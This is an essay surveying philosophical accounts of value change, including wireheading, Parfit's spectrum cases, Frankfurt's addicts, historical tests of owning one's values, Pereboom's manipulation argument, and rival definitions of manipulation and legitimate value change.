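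Parfit also describes several ranges of imaginary operations. In the Psychological Spectrum, a surgeon can flip switches that each replace a few of a man's memories and traits with Napoleon's. The first two make him more bad-tempered and stop him being upset when he sees people killed. If the surgeon flips them all, no psychological connection to the original man remains. In the Combined Spectrum, surgeons replace more and more of the cells in a person's brain and body with cells like Greta Garbo's. The person who wakes up is plainly the original after the smallest replacements and plainly not after the largest. Either some tiny difference between neighbouring cases separates life from death, or the question "Will it be me?" has no answer in the middle cases. Parfit finds the first option harder to believe.

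Each case in a spectrum is a separate operation, not a stage in one slow process, so the cases don't directly show what gradual change does. But if Parfit is right, someone who knows how much of Helen has survived, and by what causes, knows everything there is to know about her survival, even if she can't say whether Helen is "really" the same person. How much has survived depends on how much Helen has changed, not on how long the change took.

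Continuity may still matter somewhat. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer 2020) summarises the view that what matters for a person's concern about her own future is a combination of connectedness and continuity, whatever their cause. On this view, a slow change would preserve some continuity that total overnight erasure would destroy. But Parfit thought connectedness was more important, and slowing a change does not increase connectedness.

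Parfit's earlier essay *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) gives an example of slow change in which something like a person disappears. A young Russian socialist of the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, and to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. By middle age he has gradually lost them, and he asks her to release him. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that this cynical husband is only his later self.

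His wife can speak of successive selves and still accept that he is, in the ordinary sense, the same man, just as historians divide one country's history into periods. If she is right to feel loyal to the young man, the slowness of his change did not preserve what she cared about. If she is wrong, because people are entitled to change their minds, then he would seem just as entitled to the land after a sudden change, provided it came about in an acceptable way.

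### Converting and drifting

Ullmann-Margalit classifies life-changing moves by what people believe while making them. Someone who "opts" believes that she has a real choice, and that it will change her core and be irrevocable. Edward VIII, who gave up a throne to marry, may be an example. Someone who converts also knows that her life is about to change, but feels that she has no alternative, and afterwards usually regards her old life as wrong or wicked. Someone who drifts knows that she is making choices but sees none of them as big. She can tell only in retrospect that a series of small decisions determined the course of her life.

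Ullmann-Margalit says that causes and motives typically drive conversion, whereas we expect reasons to govern opting. Like a convert, Maya may have felt that she had no alternative on her night with the essay. That feeling alone doesn't make her change suspicious, because a student who follows a proof also feels compelled to accept the conclusion. To find out whether reasons moved Maya, someone would have to show her a flaw in the argument and see whether she changed her mind.

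Drifting may be less rational than converting, though Ullmann-Margalit doesn't rank the two. The convert knows that something large is at stake, and she has some view of the life she is leaving, however unfair, that a friend can dispute. The drifter may have an excellent reason for every step without ever considering whether to become the person those steps will make her. Helen had good reasons for a quiet evening, a mild drug and shorter hours, but none of them was a reason to stop caring about music and her children. Ullmann-Margalit adds that a person may be deceiving herself if she doesn't see that she is making a life-changing, irreversible commitment when an informed observer would.

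In the drifter's defence, she had no perfectly rational alternative. Ullmann-Margalit argues that even someone who opts with great care must decide by her present beliefs and desires, without knowing what beliefs and desires she will later use to judge the result. The drifter at least learns something at each step and can sometimes turn back, while a convert who thinks her old life wicked is unlikely to judge it fairly.

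Drifting can look exactly like the cautious strategy of small steps from the outside. One couple move in together to find out whether they should marry, while another do so because a lease has run out, without asking whether they should marry. Moving more slowly would not help the second couple, but stopping now and then to ask where they are heading might.

### An endpoint that cannot revise itself

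Everything so far concerns how people change, but wireheading may be bad because of the values people end up with. At fifty, Ruth and Helen both value only one pleasant feeling, and it is hard to see how either could come to value anything else. If a friend suggested that Helen take up the viola again, she would judge the suggestion by its effect on the feeling, and practice would only interrupt it. She can still change her mind about how to get the feeling, and might buy a better drug, but she has no other concern that would give her a reason to criticise her devotion to it.

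Most people have several values, and these conflict. A violist who neglects her children for a concert tour may feel guilty, and the guilt may lead her to reconsider her ambition or what she owes them. Boredom and disappointment can have the same effect. A wirehead would lose both the competing concerns and the discomfort that makes people reconsider.

Whether a person can recover from a change matters more than how fast it happens. Suppose she has a 2% chance each year of sliding into a narrow obsession. If she can never leave it, her chance of avoiding it for fifty years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. Halving the annual risk would delay the permanent loss but not prevent it. If she also has a 20% chance each year of recovering, in the long run she spends only 0.02/(0.02 + 0.20), or about 9%, of her time in the obsession. These percentages are invented,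 but the contrast holds for any chances above zero.

A bad process of value change can have a good result, and the reverse is also possible. Noah's surgeon wronged him badly, but Noah still loves his family, cares about strangers and could conceivably change his mind about either. A woman who studies wireheading for years and then freely chooses it has gone through an admirable process, but afterward she can't reconsider.

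### The hedonist defence

A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, can reply that a well-designed version of this endpoint would be no loss. The essay *Wirehead Hedonism* argues that experiments on self-stimulating rats have given people a grossly misleading picture of engineered happiness. The philosopher David Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, contrasts two prospects. One is turning matter into "utilitronium", which would experience intense, uniform bliss and nothing else. He thinks this leaves almost everyone cold, partly because they expect that the result would not be them. The other is raising a person's hedonic set-point, the level of happiness to which she tends to return. This seems to preserve most of her values, memories and preferences.

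The EA Forum page *David Pearce* describes Pearce's aim as "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss". Suppose a violist's mood ranges from −3 after a bad rehearsal to 5 after a good one. If engineers add 10 to every mood, the range becomes 7 to 15, and a good rehearsal still feels eight points better than a bad one, so she still has a reason to practise. An electrode that holds her mood at 15 whatever happens removes these differences, and she can no longer learn from them.

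*Wireheading Done Right* proposes a more elaborate design, in which the brain is rewired so that each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens itself and makes another easier to reach. It argues that drugs fail because the brain adapts to them and then swings towards misery, and that electrodes avoid the adaptation but can lead people to neglect everything else. Under the proposed design, two imaginary characters, Leona and Link, are energetic in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night. They keep learning, stay in touch with their surroundings, and can get out of loops of thought or feeling. Nobody knows how to build such a brain, and *Wireheading Done Right* predicts that it would take billions of dollars of research.

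If these designs worked, they would avoid much of what is wrong with Helen's condition. But they would do so by keeping people's many concerns and their ability to learn, which suggests that the critics were right to care about those things. A strict hedonist can value them only as means to pleasure. If a device guaranteed her the greatest possible bliss forever, she would have no further use for the viola, and Pearce's remark about losing oneself would give her no reason to refuse it.

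Leona's freedom is also limited because, although she can leave any particular pleasant state, the design requires that she always feel good. If a friend died and she concluded that grief ought to hurt, she could not act on that conclusion. Perhaps, as a hedonist might argue, the pain would add nothing if she mourned and comforted the family anyway, but Leona should be able to decide this for herself and go back if she disagrees. She would almost never be unhappy enough to want to go back, so a real way out might have to resemble Lena's clinic, with her old range of feeling restored for a time before she decides.

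It is hard to argue a hedonist out of accepting even the uniform bliss. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* presents a variant of Nozick's machine that offers pleasure greater than orgasm for the rest of an abnormally long life, but a hedonist can still call any refusal a mistake. In the online exchange *Why no wireheading*, one side suspects that people confuse their feelings about the world with caring about the world itself. The other sees no reason why maximising reward should be people's default goal when their other goals are unclear.

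Someone unsure which side is right has a reason to wait. Suppose she has forty years left. If hedonism is true, waiting a year loses her a fortieth of the bliss. If it is false, entering now loses her forty years of everything else she cared about, and she can't correct the mistake. But the same reasoning will apply next year, so unless she learns something in the meantime, she may never enter. A hedonist will point out that she would then miss all forty years of bliss.

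## Philosophical accounts of when a value is one's own

Ruth now wants the pleasant feeling more than anything else, but a surgeon gave her that desire, so it may not be her own. Philosophers have tried to say what makes a desire or value a person's own. A successful account might give a simple way to tell growth from manipulation, because people who have grown would act on their own values and manipulated people would not.

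### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in a 1971 essay, reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will* (1982). He distinguishes first-order desires from second-order desires, which are preferences about one's first-order desires. He is most interested in second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. He contrasts these with the case of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not want the craving to lead to taking the drug.

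Frankfurt then describes three addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it, but always fails to resist it. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, so he can sensibly say that the craving is a force other than his own. The wanton addict never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew it if it began to fade. He couldn't abstain if he wanted to, but he acts on the desire he wants to act on, and Frankfurt concludes that he takes the drug of his own free will.

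If Ruth's surgeon had given her only a craving for the feeling, she would still love her children and hate being drawn away from them. She would be like the unwilling addict, and Frankfurt's account would rightly imply that the craving was not her own. But the surgeon also made her approve of the craving. She is therefore a willing addict, and Frankfurt's account implies that the craving is her own.

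Frankfurt accepted this. A footnote to the essay supposes that somebody deliberately made the willing addict an addict. The addict and that person may then both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for a light going on. Frankfurt held a similar view thirty years later, in a 2002 passage that Cyr quotes in *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists*. There he considers someone who wholeheartedly acts on a desire that fits well with the rest of his psychology. For the person's responsibility, Frankfurt writes, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

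Aristotle thought people were responsible for their characters because they had helped to cause them. In lectures published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), Frankfurt argues that they become responsible by identifying with some of their traits and rejecting others, whoever caused those traits. On this view, a man who made himself cruel, but now sincerely renounces his cruelty and fights it, is still to blame for having produced it but not for its persistence.

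In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions people to like the lives it assigns them. Watson objects that these people might have all the second-order volitions Frankfurt requires. He thinks brainwashing needs a different account from compulsion, and he admits that his own theory has the same gap.

### The regress of approvals

Watson also asked, in 1975, why second-order desires should have any special authority. They are desires too, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire. If a second-order desire counts only because the person approves of it, she seems to need a third-order desire, then a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt had written that a decisive commitment to a first-order desire "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question to ask. Watson replied that this simply forbids the further questions, and that stopping there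 is arbitrary.

Watson's alternative distinguishes what a person values from what she merely desires. Her values are the aims and principles she would defend when calm and not deceiving herself. A woman whose upbringing taught her that divorce is always wrong may recoil from it even though she sees no reason to stay married. The aversion is hers in the sense that she feels it, but it isn't one of her values. This seems a good way to identify inherited attitudes that people no longer believe in. Watson adds that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of her other values, so Ruth, who has only one value left, can't reject it.

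*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) describes two further answers that Frankfurt gave to the regress. In the 1980s he compared approval to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures and checked the total can stop, because he has no reason to expect another check to give a different result. Similarly, a person can stop asking whether she approves of her approval once she finds no conflict and expects none.

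This answers the charge of arbitrariness in ordinary cases. But if somebody has tampered with the calculator, it will give the same wrong total every time, so repeating the calculation won't reveal the error. Similarly, Ruth's surgeon could have made sure that she approves of her craving, approves of that approval, and so on.

In 1992 Frankfurt proposed that the regress ends in satisfaction, a state in which a person has no tendency to change her condition. Satisfaction requires no further act of approval, so it can't restart the regress. Peeters objects that depression, boredom or laziness could also produce this state. Wireheading could produce it very reliably, since an effective electrode would remove the restlessness that makes people want to change.

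Frankfurt's later lectures make the standard even easier to meet. He says that people accept most of their own attitudes by default, hardly noticing, and that they may do so with "welcoming approval" or "in weary resignation". This is realistic, since few people have passed judgement on everything they care about. But someone whose values drifted without her noticing would then count as owning them at every stage.

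The philosopher David Velleman doubts that identification reveals what is a person's own. Peeters recounts Velleman's discussion of the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thinks the man became ill because he disowned the hatred. If so, people who sincerely say which of their motives are their own may be describing the person they would like to be.

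### Adding a history

On Frankfurt's account, whether a value is a person's own depends only on their state of mind at the time. Alfred Mele argued in the 1990s that this can't be enough. In one of his examples, Ann, a philosopher, has come to value her work above nearly everything else through her own thinking and choices. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but cares about many other things. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he hires brainwashers who study Ann, install her values in Beth without Beth's knowledge, and weaken Beth's competing values. Beth wakes up, reflects on her new devotion to philosophy, and approves of it.

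Ann and Beth are now psychologically alike in every respect that matters to Frankfurt, so he must reach the same conclusion about both. If Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's is not, the explanation must lie in how they came to have it. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes structural answers to the regress, such as Frankfurt's, from procedural answers, and names Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Mele as defenders of the latter.

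Dworkin keeps Frankfurt's idea that people must identify with their desires but adds a condition he calls procedural independence. Other people must not have produced the identification by means that subvert the person's ability to reflect. Hypnosis would presumably violate this condition, and a good education would not. But to apply it, we need to know which influences subvert reflection and which improve it, and that is a large part of telling manipulation apart from legitimate change.

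Christman leaves more of the judgement to the person. A value is her own if she would not reject it on learning how she came to have it, as long as nothing distorts her reflection. For example, a woman might take up botany because a teacher praised her drawings, then learn that he praised everyone's equally. Her interest is her own if she happily goes on collecting ferns, but not if botany now feels like a trick. This test allows that people can come to good values in undignified ways, but its result can depend heavily on when the person reflects. At thirty, Ruth would have rejected the electrode in horror, but at fifty she knows how she got it and doesn't mind.

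On Mele's account, a value isn't a person's own if somebody instilled it by bypassing her capacities to control her mental life and she can't practicably shed it. He makes an exception for people who arranged the bypassing themselves, such as someone who asks a hypnotist to rid her of a fear. The exception would cover the version of Ruth's story in which she understood the electrode and asked for it.

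None of these conditions guarantees that a person's values are good. Cyr relates Mele's story of Chuck, the killer whose values psychologists gave to the gentle Sweet Sally. As a boy, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but sometimes felt guilty about it. He set out to harden himself by performing cruel acts more and more often, until the guilt and squeamishness were gone. He planned the change, approved of each step and was pleased with the result. His values are as much his own as anybody's, so acting on one's own values can't distinguish moral growth from corruption.

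### The electrode, the cult and the slow drift

We can compare the four tests by applying them to Ruth, Helen and a man called Simon, who has joined a cult. Its members were kind to him when he was lonely. Over two years they kept him short of sleep, persuaded him to stop seeing his family, and taught him that doubt was a sin. They also gave him arguments, some of them quite good. Simon now cares most about serving the group, and he is glad he joined.

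| Test | Ruth's electrode | Simon's cult | Helen's slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: the person identifies with the desire | Her own, because she wants to act on it and feels no pull to change | His own, because he is wholeheartedly committed | Her own, because she approved each change and is content |
| Dworkin: nobody subverted her reflection | Not her own, because surgery produced the approval | Not his own, because tiredness and isolation weakened his judgement | Her own, unless the drug clouded her later judgement |
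| Christman: she would not reject it on learning its history | Unclear, because she accepts the history but the electrode may distort her reflection | Not his own while he fears doubt; his own if he still affirms it after reflecting freely | Her own, because she knows the history and accepts it |
| Mele: no bypassing that left her unable to shed it | Not her own, because the surgeon bypassed her control and she can't shed the result | Unclear, because the group partly persuaded him and partly wore him down | Her own, because she deliberated at each step, even if she can't shed the result now |

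The historical tests handle the electrode case better than Frankfurt's does, but Christman's gives a clear result only if we can say what undistorted reflection would be for someone like Ruth. She may be well informed and reason validly from the single premise that the feeling matters. If we call her reflection distorted because it starts from that premise, we are objecting to the value itself rather than to its history.

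Whether Simon's faith is his own depends on facts that the tests don't settle. He might spend several months away from the group, sleep properly, see his brother and read the cult's critics. If he then returned with his faith intact, Christman would have to count it as his own. Dworkin would need to know whether his judgement had recovered from the damage.

Helen passes every test, though there is a slight doubt about the drug. If anything went wrong on her path, the tests can't explain what it was. In the version where a drug company planned the whole course, the company didn't necessarily bypass her deliberation or damage her judgement if it only chose which true advertisement to show her and when. She might still fail Christman's test if someone told her about the plan while she had a lot left to lose. At thirty-five, when she still played the viola on Sundays, she might have been furious.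 At fifty, she would probably not object and would want a stronger drug.

### From the laboratory to an ordinary childhood

Derk Pereboom uses a series of four cases to argue that even ordinary people don't have the control over their actions that moral responsibility requires. He is arguing against compatibilists, who think people can be free and responsible even if earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything they do. In each case, Professor Plum kills a woman called White for his own advantage. He approves of the desire he acts on, could have responded to different reasons, and meets the other conditions that compatibilists usually set.

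- In the laboratory case, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain directly. Just before he starts to deliberate, they make his reasoning more selfish, and he decides to kill.
- In the programming case, neuroscientists designed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, then left him alone. His design leads him to kill.
- In the training case, Plum's family and community drilled him in selfish reasoning before he was old enough to resist. His training leads him to kill.
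- In the ordinary case, Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world. His genes and circumstances made him selfish, and this leads him to kill.

Pereboom's series of cases begins with very clear manipulation and reduces it from case to case, according to a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Pereboom claims that Plum is not responsible in the laboratory case, and that no difference between neighbouring cases is relevant to responsibility. It follows that Plum is not responsible in the ordinary case either, and neither is anyone else if determinism is true.

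The successive Gandhis each tolerated a small change and together reached a large one. Pereboom claims instead that there is no relevant difference between neighbouring cases, so there is nothing to add up. His series is also short. If Plum's responsibility rises from 0 in the laboratory to 1 in the ordinary case over three steps, at least one step must add a third or more. A compatibilist who thinks that the laboratory excuses Plum should therefore be able to point to a step where something substantial changes, whereas Gandhi's loss could be spread over a hundred pills.

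The same argument raises a problem for the historical tests if we ask whether Plum's selfishness is his own. If it isn't when neuroscientists designed it, and parents who train a child do nothing importantly different, then nobody's values are their own, and the tests rule out moral education along with brainwashing. If we start instead from the conviction that ordinary people own their values, the same similarity implies that Plum owns his selfishness even when neuroscientists designed it, and the tests don't rule out any way of instilling values.

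### How compatibilists reply

A soft-line reply looks for a relevant difference between the cases. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom says soft-liners hold that the agent is responsible in some manipulation cases but not in others, so in those others he must fail to meet some plausible condition for responsibility. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) gives a soft-line reply to the laboratory case. As its title indicates, it proposes that direct control damages Plum's capacity to act intentionally at all, which ordinary causes don't do. Even if that is right, Pereboom can begin with the programming case, where nobody interferes with Plum once his life is under way.

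1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) suggests that consent is the missing condition. In its example, manipulators alter the character of a student named Beth without her consent, and she then skips a camping trip to study. The lack of consent could be why she isn't responsible. This is plausible for adults, but the programmed Plum never had a chance to consent to his character, and nobody else had a chance to consent to theirs either.

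Mele's conditions also suggest where to draw the line. The scientists in the laboratory bypass capacities that Plum already has, whereas those who designed him at the start of his life had no such capacities to bypass. Sweet Sally similarly lost values she had lived by for years, while a person whose character somebody planned from the beginning lost no such values. Cyr agrees with Mele that there is an important asymmetry between the two kinds of story. The line seems well placed for deciding whether someone has lost her own values, but it groups the scientists who designed Plum with his parents.

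Mele also answers the suspicion that determinism, rather than manipulation, excuses people in these stories. If the process that replaced Sweet Sally's values had involved chance, so that it might have failed, she would seem no more to blame when it succeeded. So something about the brainwashing, besides its making the outcome inevitable, must excuse her.

Watson raised a different difficulty in a 1999 argument that Cyr quotes at length. People in a deterministic world could meet any conditions a compatibilist sets for free agency, so a sufficiently powerful being could deliberately create such a world and arrange for people to meet them. This applies to conditions about a person's history as well. A drug company with perfect foresight could give Helen a life of sound deliberation, with no bypassing and no clouded judgement, that led exactly where the company wanted. If there is something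 wrong with that, a test that examines only Helen and not the company will miss it.

Hard-line compatibilists accept that there is no relevant difference and conclude that the manipulated Plum is responsible. Michael McKenna defends this reply in *Resisting the manipulation argument* (2014), though he admits that it goes against an attractive intuition. Its defenders can start with the ordinary Plum, whom most of us would blame, and infer that the Plum manipulated in the laboratory is responsible too. Frankfurt similarly holds that if a manipulator gives someone a new character, that person is responsible for what she does with it, because, he says, circumstances outside our control shape everyone.

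Sweet Sally, on her one murderous day, hardly seems as much to blame as Chuck. Cyr proposes that she is responsible, but less so than he is. In his view, whether someone is responsible depends on her psychology at the time, but how responsible she is may depend on how much control she had over becoming that way. Chuck made himself cruel, while Sally became cruel entirely through bad luck. This makes the hard line much easier to accept, though some will still find it strange to blame Sally at all.

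Even on the hard line, the surgeon who operated on Ruth is still to blame. Someone kidnapped and taken to a foreign city may rightly call it home after thirty years, but the kidnapping was still a crime. Frankfurt's footnote about the addict is consistent with this, since the person who addicted him is also fully responsible. Ruth's love of the feeling can therefore be her own now, even though the surgeon wronged her by giving it to her. Whether he wronged her depends on what he did to her as she was before the operation, when she had other values.

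### Children

Young children have no such earlier values, or only very slight ones. Frankfurt classes them with animals as wantons, who follow their strongest impulses without caring what sort of creature that makes them. A two-year-old who learns to share her toys has not endorsed sharing, nor did she first decide to become generous. If a value were one's own only when one endorsed it on the basis of earlier values, no one could acquire a first value of their own.

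Cyr asks readers to think of the first act for which they were morally responsible, perhaps at the age of four or five. They were presumably less responsible for it than for what they do today, because they understood less and had less control over their conduct. The example implies that a person can be responsible for an act without a history of responsible choices, since she has no such history at her first responsible act. Whatever she needs to be responsible for that act must come from other people and luck.

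The historical tests are hard to apply to early childhood, because parents can't subvert a capacity for reflection that hasn't developed yet, or bypass controls that a baby doesn't have. Christman's question can be asked once the child has grown up, when she can look back at her upbringing and decide whether to reject what it gave her. But she will judge her upbringing with the mind it produced, so if Simon has children in the cult, they may look back on their childhood with complete approval.

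Perhaps we should judge an upbringing partly by what it leaves the child able to do. Suppose two girls are both taught to care about their parents' religion. Miriam's parents answer her questions, let her stay with cousins who believe other things, and tell her that they would still love her if she left. Judith's parents make her feel sick with fear whenever she doubts. Neither girl chose her faith, and at ten they may be equally devout. But Miriam is becoming able to reconsider her faith, while Judith's parents are making sure that she never can. This test doesn't require an earlier self, and by it there is also something wrong with Ruth's operation and with the condition Helen ends up in.

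However, the test can't require that children be able to discard everything their parents teach them. Most parents want their daughter to be horrified by cruelty before she can follow an argument for why she should be. They hope she will never be able to shed that value, and few people would think they had wronged her by instilling it.

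## Accounts of manipulation and of legitimate value change

A woman may approve of her values whether her parents gave her a lasting horror of cruelty or a drug company planned her values for twenty years. It is hard to distinguish these cases with tests that examine only the woman. Accounts of manipulation focus instead on the influence, and often on the state of mind of whoever exerts it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers avoid putting wrongness into the definition of manipulation and ask separately what makes manipulation wrong. This is because if manipulation meant wrongful influence, we would have to know that the company had wronged Helen before calling it manipulative, and calling it manipulative would not explain why its influence was wrong.

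### Bypassing reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He objects that manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy and may lead them to choose what suits the manipulator instead of what is good for them. What Ruth's surgeon did fits this definition because it gave her nothing to reflect on.

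It is harder to say how much an influence must engage reason to avoid being manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If only influences that bypass deliberation altogether are manipulative, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then nagging isn't manipulative, because its target still deliberates. If any non-rational influence counts as manipulation, then a doctor who shows a smoker photographs of diseased lungs is manipulating him, and so is an applicant who wears a suit to an interview. If emotions can be reasons too, the photographs do engage reason, but then we need to know which appeals to emotion are acceptable, which the definition was supposed to tell us.

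Some manipulation depends on good reasoning. The philosopher Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* repeats an example set in the Second World War. American soldiers would fight only if it was common knowledge among them that nobody would defect. Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to black soldiers who changed sides. The black soldiers knew this was a lie, but the white soldiers couldn't be sure that the black soldiers knew, and even an unprejudiced white soldier could expect some of his comrades to be racist. Trust broke down and the army withdrew the black units. The trick worked although nobody believed the promise, and it would have failed if the soldiers couldn't reason about one another's beliefs.

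In the version of Helen's story with the scheming company, she deliberated about every step, but the company kept her from deliberating about the whole course. Whether it sufficiently engaged her reason therefore depends on whether we mean her reasoning about the steps or about the course. Sunstein's own examples can have this form. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he mentions manipulating people into spending hours on social media. Someone might sincerely approve of every additional five minutes without ever considering the total.

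### The influencer's own ideals

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals that they can fall short of. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice. On his account, manipulating people means trying to move them away from what the influencer takes to be these ideals.

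The last clause explains why one person can be manipulating others while someone else who does the same thing is not. A preacher who believes in hell and frightens his congregation is trying to make them feel the fear he thinks the facts call for. An unbeliever who delivers the same sermon to fill the collection plate is manipulating them. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant recent effort to clarify the concept.

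A case by Anne Barnhill, which Klenk quotes, is a problem for this account. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike sincerely thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty, so by his own standards he has improved her emotions, even though this is a clear case of a guilt trip.

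Some theorists respond by judging influence against the correct ideals instead of the influencer's. On this view, Mike manipulates Janice if her guilt is excessive, but an honest preacher who is wrong about hell is also a manipulator. In 2025 Noggle proposed that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including the mistake of acting against one's better judgment. Mike would then be manipulating Janice if she still thinks she should go but cancels because he has worn her down.

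On Noggle's original account, whether a slow change in someone's values counts as manipulation depends entirely on what the planner believes. The drug company's directors don't manipulate Helen if they are devout hedonists who think they are leading her towards better desires, but they do if they privately find her new life pathetic. The advertisements and her reasons for each step could be identical in both cases. This may be a sensible way to judge the directors, but Helen can't use it to find out whether she has grown.

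### Influence that stays hidden and influence that doesn't

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making in a way that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. People who discover such an influence feel "played" because they realise they had not understood their own motives.

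But many manipulative influences are visible. Janice may know exactly what her father is doing. In a case by Moti Gorin, which Klenk also quotes, a man competes for promotion with a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and he is open about wanting her to relapse. In a bad week she gives in, and she loses the promotion because of the days she misses at work.

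Klenk's own example is closer to a change in values. Zaire, an expert in online marketing, has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to wonder whether she should have children.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that overt guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at covert ones. In their view, people who know about an influence can take it into account like any other consideration. Klenk objects that whether someone manipulates should depend on what they do, not on whether the victim notices. He adds that if noticing were enough to prevent manipulation, victims could be at fault for not noticing, and governments would be tempted to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

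The drinking case seems to refute the reply, since the woman's craving doesn't weaken when she knows what her rival wants. Zaire's case is less clear. The advertisements might have made her consider a question she had been avoiding, as a friend's new baby might have done. Before calling her manipulated, we need to know something about how the advertisements influenced her, not just that they did.

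Each step of a slow influence can also be open while its overall direction is hidden. Helen saw all the company's advertisements and could have listed them, but the plan connecting them was secret. If the company had printed the plan on the packet, the influence would not count as manipulation under the hidden-influence account, even though a thirty-year-old who laughed at the warning might still change in the same way.

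### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows her any reasons to do so. He may care a great deal whether she has such reasons, as parents usually do, but he would have used the same method even if it had revealed none of them. Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "carelessness" suggested that manipulators are lazy rather than cunning.

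Klenk's account handles open manipulation well. Zaire's advertisers want her to buy things for a baby and don't care whether their pictures help her see why she might want a baby. But the account also covers a father who sings his son to sleep and the applicant in the suit. Klenk accepts this breadth. He uses "manipulation" as a neutral term and suspects that it is often permissible, especially with young children. His definition therefore identifies a kind of influence but doesn't specify when it is wrong.

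The definition may also be too narrow. Suppose an uncle wants his niece to become a doctor. Every week he tells her a true fact, chosen because it gives her a reason to go into medicine, and he hides every fact that counts against it. He isn't a manipulator by Klenk's definition, because he cares whether his method reveals the reasons for the choice he wants, but his niece will probably feel manipulated when she finds out.

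The definition gives different results in Helen's case depending on what we take the company's aim to be. The company may have carefully chosen its advertisement for quiet evenings to show her real reasons to stay at home. But it also wanted her to end up valuing only the feeling, and it didn't care whether anything it showed her was a reason for that. On Klenk's account, the plan can be manipulative even if no single advertisement is, but this result is possible only where somebody has a plan.

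Manipulation and growth can also occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return. If a friend plays on her feelings to keep her away, he is manipulating her in support of her own decision. Helping her some other way would have been better, but few people would call his conduct wrong on balance, and it may well make her freer. The fact that a person was manipulated therefore doesn't show that her new values are worse or that she should try to get rid of them.

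### When nobody is steering

All four accounts describe something one party does to another. In the original version of Helen's story, nobody planned anything, so none of the accounts applies, although she ends up with the same values.

Perhaps drift can ruin someone's life without wronging them, as an avalanche can kill a climber without wronging him. Still, someone may have had a duty to interrupt the drift. The philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of trying too much to influence others. The opposite vice is failing to speak up when we should, such as by letting a drunk guest drive home. Helen's oldest friend in the quartet may have watched her give up one thing after another and said nothing because she seemed content. If he owed her a warning, he wronged her, even though he didn't cause the drift.

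A program that tries out many kinds of content and notifications and keeps whichever hold people's attention is harder to judge. It may settle on methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, although nobody did. Some philosophers say that such a program manipulates people only in a loose sense. Another answer is that the designers are at fault if they didn't take enough care to prevent this. This answer is more useful because it identifies people who could have acted differently. By this standard, the hundred people who each nudged Helen once are not at fault, but a regulator who could see how the nudges added up and did nothing might be.

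A person's drift can also wrong other people. Helen's children still have a claim on her after she stops feeling it. But if her friends warned her, no one was negligent, and she still does her duty to her family, it is hard to say that anyone was wronged. She has then suffered a misfortune, which others might still have good reason to prevent.

### Ammann's account of legitimacy

Ammann's account starts from the change instead of the influencer, so it applies to Helen's path whether or not anyone planned it. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns how a government came to power and how it acts. A legitimate parliament can still pass a foolish law. Ammann likewise judges only the process by which values change. She thinks it may be confused to ask whether the change itself is good, because a change in values also changes the standard for judging it.

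She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it and falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely until he appreciates the music as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love the music. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a platform shows its users, supplies a stream of videos about the joys of jazz. Within weeks Finley is obsessed, and goes to concerts and reads books about it.

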